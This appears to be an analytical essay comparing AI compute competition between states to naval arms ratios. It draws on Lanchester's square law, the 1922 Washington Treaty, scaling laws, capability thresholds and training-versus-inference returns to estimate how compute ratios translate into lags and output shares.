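If each fleet loses ships at a rate proportional to the number and quality of enemy ships still firing, then αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, where A and B are the numbers of ships on each side and α and β are the quality of each ship. Fighting strength therefore rises with the square of numbers but only in proportion to quality. If 100 ships fight 60 of equal quality to the end, the larger fleet sinks all 60 and has √(100² − 60²) = 80 left. The smaller fleet's ships would have to be about 2.8 times as effective to match the larger fleet.

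The advantage arises because the side losing faster also shoots less. In a battle worked through on NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, the stronger fleet sinks two enemy ships in 28 minutes and loses its own first ship only after 35. It then sinks the last two without further loss.

All of this assumes that every ship can fire at any enemy, that gunners switch to a new target as soon as one sinks, and that nobody retreats or brings up reinforcements. If the ships have to fight one at a time, as in a narrow strait, numbers are no longer squared, and the ratio of losses depends only on the quality of the ships. Splitting a fleet also weakens it. If an enemy can fight two squadrons of 50 one after the other, their combined strength is 50² + 50² = 5,000, against 10,000 for a single fleet of 100, so a fleet of 71 could just about match them.

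Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's equations contain no luck, so the stronger side always wins, which corresponds to an infinite m in the ratio formula rather than m = 2. The square in the square law determines how badly the weaker side loses. With m = 2 in the ratio formula, a fleet of 60 has a 26% chance of beating a fleet of 100, while under Lanchester's equations it has no chance.

### The naval ratio of 1922

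The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, which gave the United States 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The three countries scrapped or cancelled 66 ships (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*). The American and Japanese navies had both calculated what the ratio would mean in a war.

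Japan had demanded 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, but the historian Sadao Asada shows in *From Washington to London* (1994) that Japanese officers considered it the difference between victory and defeat. They reasoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be at least 50% larger than the defending fleet, so Japan needed more than two-thirds of the American strength. With Japan at 70%, the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, which was not quite enough, but with Japan at 60% the American fleet would be 67% larger. The Japanese naval staff concluded from a confidential American war plan and other intelligence that the US Navy also thought it needed a margin of three to two.

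American officers used a different rule and reached a similar conclusion. They assumed that a fleet lost 10% of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, according to *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* (Zimm, 2009). At 3,000 miles, a ratio of 10 to 7 would become 7 to 7, and 10 to 6 would become 7 to 6. American planners considered even 7 to 6 barely adequate, and their war games of a direct advance to the Philippines often ended in disaster.

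Under the square law, the dispute was over whether Japan would have a strength of 49 or 36 against an American 100. This makes the extra tonnage look more valuable, since it would have raised Japan's strength by more than a third. But the square law alone doesn't explain why 70% meant safety. At full strength the American fleet wins either way, keeping 71% of its ships against a Japanese fleet of 70 and 80% against a fleet of 60. The case for 70% depends on distance. If the voyage reduces the American fleet from 100 to 70, a Japanese fleet of 70 fights it to a draw, and a fleet of 60 loses.

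The rules that Asada and Zimm document are therefore simple margins and subtractions. The US Naval War College did use a square in its calculations, though not under Lanchester's name. From the early 1920s the college rated each ship by multiplying the damage it could take by the damage it could inflict. Both quantities grow with the size of a fleet, so comparing whole fleets this way produces a square. By the college's 1936 figures, the American battle fleet could absorb 1.7 times as many hits as Japan's and had 1.7 times as many heavy guns. Multiplying these gives an advantage of 2.8 to 1, almost exactly the square of 10 to 6. American armour suited the ranges at which the navy expected to fight, which raised the advantage to about 4 to 1.

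Zimm uses Lanchester, citing a 1950 textbook, to argue that from this starting point the American fleet would suffer only a sixteenth of Japan's losses. That overstates the American advantage. If the Japanese fleet initially loses strength four times as fast as the American fleet, Lanchester's equations imply that the American fleet will lose about 13% of its strength by the time it has destroyed the Japanese fleet, more than twice Zimm's figure.

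Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% because he thought American bases in the western Pacific mattered more than a few more percentage points of tonnage. In return, the United States agreed not to strengthen its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. John Maurer argues in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite the lower ratio. The American negotiators thought they were giving up little because they expected Congress to refuse to fund large bases there anyway.

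American war planning supports Maurer's view. *The US Navy in the Pacific*, a chapter in the same volume as Asada's, reports that in 1928 army officers thought the forts at the entrance to Manila Bay could hold out for no more than 90 days. The planners also refused to risk their heaviest ships near Japan until they had a large floating dry dock in the Philippines, so that stage of the campaign would come about 450 days after mobilisation. The United States had no quick way to use its advantage, although the treaty had left it with 1.67 times Japan's battleship tonnage.

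Many Japanese officers focused only on the 60% figure. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, objected that the treaty compared fleets in peacetime and ignored how fast American industry could build once a war began. He concluded that Japan needed a larger fleet at the outset. Katō Tomosaburō thought the same industrial gap was a reason to accept the treaty, because without one Japan would lose the race and end up with less than 60%. After he died in 1923, his opponents gained influence in the naval staff.

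The ratio also depended on both sides building what the treaty allowed and reporting it honestly. Japan tried to make up for its smaller fleet by building better ships, and some weighed well over what it declared. Zimm notes that Japan listed two carriers at 10,500 tons each when they exceeded 18,000. The United States, meanwhile, had not built all the cruisers and destroyers the treaties permitted. By 1936 the two navies' total tonnage was close to the 10 to 7 ratio Japan had always wanted.

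Japan left the treaty system that year anyway. Its navy had demanded a drastic revision in 1934. In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) calls the rejection of arms control a decisive step towards the Pacific War. Maurer and Maurer explain the timing partly by Japanese leaders' belief that the United States lacked the will to use its industrial strength. That belief was badly wrong. On 1 December 1941 the United States had 82 major warships under construction to Japan's 21. Japan's ratio had already peaked, and its leaders attacked while they still had a head start.

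### Peace, production and defence

The ratio formula always predicts a contest. If neither side arms, each has a 50% chance of the prize, and either side can raise its chance to 100% by committing a single unit. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw, since countries sometimes stay at peace and sometimes give in without a fight. His difference formula allows both outcomes. With k at 0.04, two sides that each value the prize at 100 do best to commit nothing as long as the other does the same. If one of them values it at 400, that side commits about 66 units, and the other gives in, commits nothing and keeps a 7% share.

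The formulas also use the resources each side commits to the contest, which can be very different from the resources it holds. A state with seven times its rival's compute might use most of it for chatbots and video recommendations. If it commits 10% to a strategic project and the rival commits 70%, the two are equal in the contest, but counting chips under a treaty would not reveal this.

In Tullock's formula the prize is fixed, so one side can gain only what the other loses. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* compares this with models in which the contestants both produce the prize and fight over it. Adding a contestant to a rent-seeking model divides the same prize among more claimants, but in a production model it also makes the prize larger. Compute can also enlarge the prize. If AI makes medicine or energy cheaper, a state with a tenth of the chips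 may gain a great deal in absolute terms while its chance of winning a conflict stays the same.

The chances in a contest must also add up to 100%, so whatever power one side gains, the other loses. But two states can both be strong at resisting coercion, as the United States and Japan were in the Pacific in the 1920s. Asada observes that the treaty had made it infeasible for either navy to wage an offensive war across the ocean. Neither country could therefore coerce the other at home, though the United States had five battleships for every three of Japan's.

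## Capability thresholds and diminishing returns to training compute

The exponent m in the contest formula depends partly on how much capability a developer gains from extra compute. If ten times the compute produced only a slightly better model, a state with a tenth of its rival's chips would be close behind. But if an important capability required more training compute than the smaller state had, that state would lack the capability entirely. Research on training gives some support to both possibilities.

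### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers measure a model's error as loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, along a curve called a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, in which C is the number of operations in the training run:

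L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

No amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss above 1.7 shrinks by 30% each time compute rises tenfold, so halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations cuts the loss by 0.087, the next tenfold increase cuts it by 0.061, and the one after that by 0.043.

Suppose one state can train a model using 10²⁶ operations and its rival can use only 10²⁵. (The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.) By this formula, their models have losses of 1.80 and 1.84. The tenfold lead in compute lowers the loss by about 2%, which seems like a small strategic advantage.

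### The Meek Models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that even enormous leads in compute will eventually matter little. They compare two developers who each start with $1,000 to spend on a training run. One multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, while the other, the "meek" one, never spends more than $1,000. Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The meek developer's effective compute (operations adjusted for better methods) therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's about 14-fold.

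At first the leader pulls ahead. With the formula above, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years, at about a quarter of the above-floor loss they both started with. The leader is then using 70 times as much compute as the meek developer. After ten years it is using about 340,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to a tenth of that starting loss, because the leader is almost at the floor and has little room to improve, while the meek developer is still improving. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the gap peaks at about ten years instead of three, but it still closes eventually.

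An agreed split would be better for the smaller party than this, because the ratio of compute would stay fixed instead of growing. At 10 to 1, the smaller party's above-floor loss would always be about 1.4 times the larger party's, but the gap would shrink from the first year because both would be falling towards zero.

The argument assumes that both developers are training models on the same fixed task, predicting human text. That takes a limited number of abilities, and a model that has nearly all of them can't get much further ahead. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results, has no such limit, and neither does training on data that models generate themselves. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their result holds in these cases. The exception is a large one, because developers make reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning.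 In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on an index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The paper's own data are mixed too. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the best model that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens was quickly catching up with the best model at any price. But a low price per token doesn't mean a model was cheap to train. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap was constant or growing.

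### Small errors and long tasks

A small difference in error can also matter a great deal when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails the whole task if it makes one mistake. The longest task it can complete with a success rate of s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

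In the experiment, models received a list of words with a number attached to each. Every turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because models became less accurate when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the formula leaves out. Reasoning models avoided this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not get through four steps when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning version, R1, could do more than 100.

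Ten times the compute would not produce a change that large by the scaling law alone. If errors per step are proportional to the loss above the floor, a tenfold lead cuts them by 30%, and the leader's model can do tasks about 43% longer. Actual models seem to gain more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures tasks by how long they take a person. It finds that OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at about the same rate as the length of software task its models could complete, while better methods multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 each year. Those figures imply that task length rises roughly with the square root of training compute, so a tenfold lead makes the longest feasible task about three times as long. The paper also compares models of different sizes within two families and finds a steady relationship that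 may flatten at the top.

A threefold advantage in the length of task that models can handle is decisive only when the important task falls between the two states' limits. If the larger state's models can handle 30 hours of skilled work and the smaller state's can handle 10, only the larger state's models can carry out a 20-hour operation, but both states' models can carry out a 5-hour one.

Mistakes seem to matter less in office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI output on text-based tasks from their own fields. When a task took a person ten times as long, the models' success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points from an average of 60%. Larger models did better mainly on the shorter tasks, the opposite of what the work of Sinha and colleagues suggests. But the workers were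 judging whether a manager would accept a piece of writing. Breaking into a defended network is probably more like the running total, since one mistake can end the attempt.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) narrows the Meek Models argument, which came from the same MIT group. It shows that whether a lead fades depends on the measure of capability, and that the same models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Developers converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, but the leader can stay ahead indefinitely on a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can complete. The gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

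Fogelson and colleagues' clearest example is chess. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a better engine adds nothing against human opponents, though it still wins games against other engines. Similarly, a state looking for flaws in an old industrial control system faces a fixed problem, and a good enough model will solve it whatever models a rival has. But if the rival's models are also finding and repairing those flaws, the state needs to keep up with the rival. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a country's compute only delays its ability to solve fixed problems, but can keep it behind in open-ended competition.

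### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A minimum scale would matter most if an ability were missing from one model and fully present in a slightly larger one. Wei and colleagues reported jumps like this in 2022, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). On some tasks, including some that needed several steps of reasoning, the models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

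Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring method could explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets 70% of digits right will score about 3%. At 80% it will score 11%, at 90% 35%, and at 99% 90%. The ability would seem to arrive suddenly if only whole answers were scored, even though accuracy per digit had been rising all along.

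Later experiments have not settled the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures on two knowledge tests, and performance still began to rise only after the loss fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained from different random starting points fall into distinct clusters of better and worse results, even on a continuous measure, so an apparent size threshold may be partly luck. By contrast, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp jump.

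Those benchmarks combine many questions, so they could hide sudden changes in particular abilities. Even if all the underlying improvement is gradual, many strategic uses, such as breaking into a network, are all-or-nothing like the ten-digit answer. Gradual improvement does make such a threshold easier to anticipate, and it helps the holder with less compute estimate when its own models will cross it.

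### Minimum scale and concentration

Thresholds can help the smaller holder as well as hurt it. Suppose some capability needs a training run of 10²⁷ operations. A state with enough compute for only half of that doesn't have the capability. A state with enough for three times as much has it, and would still have it if its rival had enough for thirty times as much. In the contest formula, m would be very high near the threshold and close to zero once both sides were past it, so an extra percentage point of compute could be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on where the two sides are relative to the threshold.

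The minimum compute needed for any given ability falls as methods improve, but the compute needed to match the best model has risen. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Over that period, the least compute with which a major developer reached a modest fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Mertens et al. attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and the top model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much as the top model at the start.

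According to Epoch AI, the compute used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the *AI Index Report* estimates that the world's stock of compute is growing 3.3-fold a year. A state with a fixed share of that stock might have enough today for ten frontier runs at once. If both rates continued, in about five and a half years it would not have enough to finish even one on schedule. The fivefold rate may not last, because about a third of the growth has come from longer runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027.

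A small fraction of a country's chips can be enough for the single large cluster that CSIS considers decisive. When CSIS made its estimates, the largest American cluster was xAI's in Memphis, with about 100,000 GPUs. China would have needed only about 2% of its projected 4.6 million accelerators to build one as large. CSIS thought China could also match the next clusters it expected, which would have 300,000 to a million GPUs. The largest site Epoch AI knows of is now Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100e. That is about half the compute available to China in the *Lithography Lever* interview's worst case for the United States. A state can put half its compute in one place only by giving up many other uses.

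American compute is divided among competing firms. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks OpenAI first, with about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (plausible range 1.25–2.2 million), though Google DeepMind may have had more.

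The best-supplied laboratory in the world probably had little more than a tenth of the world's compute. A state with a tenth could have matched it by putting every chip into one project. The state might even have had more compute for research and training, because OpenAI used about half of its own to serve customers. For a contest between single projects, the relevant ratio was therefore close to 1 to 1, although the ratio between national totals was roughly 7 to 1.

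That comparison depends on American firms continuing to compete with each other. If Washington had pooled the five laboratories' compute, the combined project would have had 6.1 million H100e, almost four times as much as a state with a tenth of the world's operating stock. The market may also concentrate compute without government intervention. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their combined share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. A state that kept a tenth of the world's compute throughout would start with as much as one of the two firms and end with a quarter as much.

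### The delay that a ratio implies

The larger holder of compute has usually crossed a capability threshold before better methods and cheaper chips bring it within the smaller holder's reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The paper argues that falling costs spread capabilities while the biggest spenders continue to discover new ones first. The ratio between two holders' compute can therefore be expressed as the delay before the smaller one reaches a threshold the larger one has crossed.

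Let the smaller holder's effective compute for its largest training run be C today, and let it grow by a factor of g each year. The larger holder has R times as much and grows at the same rate. If a capability needs an effective compute of T, the larger holder reaches it at time t₁ and the smaller at time t₂, where

R × C × g^t₁ = T and C × g^t₂ = T

Setting the left-hand sides equal gives g^(t₂ − t₁) = R, and so

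lag = t₂ − t₁ = ln(R) / ln(g)

As long as growth stays at g, the lag does not depend on T. It is the same for an easy capability as for a hard one, although both states reach the hard one later.

The growth factor g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly improvement in methods. Several estimates put the improvement in methods at around threefold. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use 2.8, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5, and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson find a 7.5-fold shared gain between early 2023 and late 2024, which is also roughly threefold a year. If training compute grows fivefold, g is 15. But a state with a fixed share of the world's chips can't indefinitely increase its training runs faster than its chip stock. If its training compute grows 3.3-fold, like the world's stock, g is about 10. If compute grows fivefold and methods don't improve, g is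 5, and if the chip stock stays constant and only methods improve, g is 3.

| Compute ratio R | g = 15 | g = 10 | g = 5 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 7 to 1 | 9 months | 10 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 10 to 1 | 10 months | 12 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| 20 to 1 | 13 months | 16 months | 22 months | 33 months |
| 30 to 1 | 15 months | 18 months | 25 months | 37 months |

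For a split of national stocks, g = 10 is probably the best current guess, and at that value a tenfold compute lead equals a one-year lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold lead with one to two years, which implies a g between about 3 and 10.

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, big changes in shares have small effects on it. At g = 10, going from the 10% in Moolenaar's letter to the 5% in the SCALE Act would put China less than four months further behind. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives a lag about six weeks longer than a ratio of 7 to 1. Changes in growth matter at least as much. An agreement that left the ratio at 10 to 1 but froze the number of chips would lengthen the lag from 12 months to 25.

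The formula assumes that R stays the same. If the American lead is growing, R should be the ratio when the United States crosses the threshold, and g should be China's growth from then on. The formula also assumes that each side puts the same fraction of its compute into its largest run. For a state that concentrates its chips, R is smaller than the national totals suggest, as the comparison with OpenAI showed.

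The formula also holds only if new methods reach both sides at the same time. The lag will be longer than the formula gives if the leader keeps its discoveries secret, and may be much shorter if the follower can copy a finished model. The formula also doesn't account for the leader using its extra compute to speed up its own research.

Even shared methods may help the state with more compute more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. The main one was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. In their experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, though they trained only very small models and extrapolated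 from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where better methods do nothing for a developer until it has enough compute to use them. If the smaller state has a tenth of the larger state's compute and its methods improve only twofold a year instead of threefold, its lag grows from 12 months to about 15 while chips are still multiplying, or from 25 months to 40 with chips frozen.

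A freeze on chips would probably slow improvement in methods as well. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers need growing amounts of compute for experiments to keep improving methods at the same rate. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year after a freeze, a 10 to 1 ratio would mean a lag of almost six years. If methods stopped improving, a state below a threshold would stay below it for as long as the agreement lasted. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues avoids this by setting the same ceiling on training runs for every state, which makes R for training equal to 1 regardless of how many chips each state has.

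## Increasing returns when the same chips train and run models

The lag measures how far apart two states' best models are, but not how many copies each state can run. Epoch AI bases its argument for increasing returns on what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI. Employers have to train each human worker separately, but a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, at a few dozen GPUs per copy.

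### From chips to output

Let T be the compute a developer uses to train a model, I the compute it uses to run the model, and f(T, I) the resulting output, such as lines of code of a given quality. Epoch AI makes two assumptions about f.

The first is that output is proportional to inference compute. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the work the model does per unit of inference compute.

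The second is that training can replace inference at a constant rate. A better-trained model may need fewer attempts at a task, or it may be smaller and so cheaper to run. If a developer divides its training compute by x, it can keep output the same by multiplying its inference compute by x to the power c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

When c is 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference to do the same work. When c is 2, it needs a hundred times. Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I × T^c), which by the first assumption is g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant,

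output ∝ I × T^c

A developer that doubles its chips can double both training compute (T) and inference compute (I), which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). In Epoch AI's example, where c is 1, a developer starts with 10²⁶ operations each for training and inference. Doubling either one doubles output, so doubling both quadruples output with twice the compute.

The best division of compute between training and inference also depends on c. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that a developer should put a fraction c/(1 + c) into training, which is half when c is 1. In that case, a developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units for each. OpenAI is close to an even split, having used about half its compute to serve customers.

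If two states divide their compute in the same way, each one's output is proportional to its compute raised to the power 1 + c. The smaller state's share of their combined output then follows the ratio formula for contests, with 1 + c in place of m.

| Smaller state's share of compute | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| 25% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
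| 10% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a state with a quarter of the compute produces a tenth of the output, and the 7 to 1 American lead over China in compute becomes a 49 to 1 lead in output. Near an even split, a small gain in compute share also brings a larger gain in output share. A state that went from 40% of the compute to 45% would raise its share of output from 31% to 40%.

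### Estimates of c

The figure of 1 comes from work that predates reasoning models. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) studied five techniques and concluded that cutting training compute by a factor of ten usually requires somewhat more than ten times the inference compute. The rate varied a good deal. For programs that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves, c was about 1.6 among weak players and 0.7 among strong ones, and near perfect play one kind of compute could no longer be traded for the other. In coding and formal mathematics, where a computer can check answers with little compute, a model with a thousandth of the training compute could compensate with about a million times the inference compute, which means a c of about 2.

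*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) repeated the comparison with reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%. Models with ten times the training compute needed 111,000. The paper puts c at 1.4, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, which gives a c of about 1.2. Under the usual training recipe, a model with a tenth of the training compute also has about a third of the parameters, so it uses about a third of the compute per token. Adjusting for this lowers c to roughly 0.7.

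In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord gets different values of c for different kinds of training. He read the slopes off OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 models and found that ten times as much reinforcement learning was worth only about three times as much inference, a c of about 0.5. For pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, he uses older estimates that 100 times the training is worth 1,000 times the inference, a c of 1.5.

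Reinforcement learning at first seemed to need little compute for the gains it produced, because developers had done so little of it. Ord suggests that the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 may have added only about a tenth to total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. If pre-training has stalled, as Ord believes, most additional training compute will go into reinforcement learning and c will be closer to 0.5. But a state with ten times its rival's chips may be able to do ten times as much of both. If the gains were additive, c would be 2.

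Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's slopes are based on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning. A similar change would raise Ord's slope of 0.5 to about 1.

A state with a quarter of the compute produces 16% of the output if c is 0.5 and 6% if c is 1.5. The evidence is too weak to choose a figure within that range, but even 16% is well below the state's share of compute.

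### Where extra training stops helping

Training and inference compute can replace each other only within limits. Villalobos and Atkinson found that most techniques could save about a factor of ten in one by using more of the other, and that combining techniques could save perhaps a factor of 100 to 1,000. Returns can still increase despite these limits, because a state that increases T and I together keeps their ratio the same and never has to replace much of one with the other.

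Increasing returns fade once more training no longer improves performance on the task. Suppose two states have 75 and 25 units of compute, and training stops helping at 10 units. Each state trains on 10 units and runs copies of its model on the rest, leaving 65 and 15. The smaller state produces 19% of the output, compared with 10% if training had kept helping. If training stops helping at 1 unit, the smaller state produces over 24%. Its share is still slightly below a quarter because training takes up a larger fraction of its chips than of the larger state's.

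So the smaller state does best at tasks that modest models already do well. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

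On hard problems, extra inference may not be a practical substitute for a better model. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the success rate falls exponentially as problems get larger, and that it falls more slowly in models with more parameters. Suppose the larger of two models can handle problems twice the size at the same success rate. On a problem that the larger model solves once in 148 attempts, the smaller model succeeds once in 22,000. On a problem twice as large, the larger model succeeds once in 22,000 attempts and the smaller model once in 485 million, so no single value of c describes both cases.

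*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic trade but not the constant rate. The paper fits formulas to 106 models, all with under a billion parameters, and finds that a developer who plans to take many attempts at each problem should train a smaller model on more text. In one of the formulas, the error is a sum of separate terms for model size, training data and number of attempts. More attempts shrink only the last term, so they can't remove the error from using too small a model.

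The table also measures the quantity of work at a fixed quality, not the quality of the best work. The Meek Models paper, by Gundlach and colleagues, assumes the same one-for-one trade between training and inference as Epoch AI does at c = 1, but still concludes that returns diminish, because it measures loss rather than the quantity of work. Ord reports that models often need 100 times the inference to go from 20% to 80% on a reasoning test, or about 9 percentage points per doubling. At c = 1, a state that doubled its compute could therefore monitor four times as many phone calls at the same standard, while getting only slightly better answers to its hardest question.

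### Shared and duplicated training

If both states run the same model, T is the same for both and the output ratio depends only on I. A state with a tenth of the other's inference compute then produces a tenth of the other's output. The draft treaty's equal ceiling on training runs would have much the same effect if both states had equally good methods.

Free access to someone else's model helps the smaller state even more, because it can then use all its chips for inference. In the 75/25 split, suppose the larger state spends half its compute on developing a model and publishes the result. It has 37.5 units left to run copies on, while the smaller state has 25 and so produces 40% of the output. With a 60/40 split, the smaller state would produce 57%. States that agreed to share models would therefore also need to divide the compute burden of developing them.

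Developing a model takes much more compute than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to work such as experiments and generating data, which a state can skip if it downloads a finished model.

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download the models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, a four-month lag is a 2.15-fold gap in effective training compute. With c = 1 and the same 75/25 split, the larger state runs a closed model on 37.5 units, and the smaller state runs an open-weight model that is four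 months behind on all 25 of its units. The smaller state then produces 24% of the output, almost equal to its share of the compute. If it trained its own model, it would produce 10%.

China may not get all of this gain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that many developers of open models are Chinese, so China is paying for much of the training. China also needs chips to run open models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects open weights to become somewhat less important if developers rely more on inference after a model's release.

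The United States loses some of its increasing returns because its developers don't share models with each other. Suppose a state with 90 units divides them among five equal laboratories, each of which trains its own model, while a rival puts 10 units into one project. At c = 1, the rival produces 6% of the combined output instead of 1%. If the larger state had nine laboratories, the rival would produce exactly 10%. (This ignores whatever the laboratories gain from competing.)

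### Falling prices

Epoch AI's model does not account for prices, although more output normally makes each unit cheaper. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% and total spending hardly changes. With an elasticity of 1.1, producing nine times as much would cut the price by 86% and raise revenue by only 22%.

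The effect on each state's share of revenue depends on whether the two states sell in the same market. If both sell in one world market, they get the same price, and the smaller state's share of revenue equals its share of output. If each sells only at home and the two markets have the same demand, a state with a quarter of the compute would produce a tenth of the output but earn 45% of the combined revenue. The American and Chinese markets are somewhere between these two cases. Prices may not fall this way for now, because demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply as of June 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate.

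A state that uses models for its own intelligence or military work doesn't have to worry about price. But it will do the most valuable tasks first, so doubling the number of tasks may yield much less than double the value.

### Ten times as many workers

Lennart Heim thinks the number of models a country can run matters more than whether it has the best one. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year and argued that America's real advantage lay in the total number of its chips. He compares compute to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or as many of each. If AI systems are "virtual employees", the United States, with about ten times China's compute, can employ "proportionally more" of them. (The chart in the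 same article gives the United States 77% of world compute and China 12%, which is a ratio of 6.4 to 1.)

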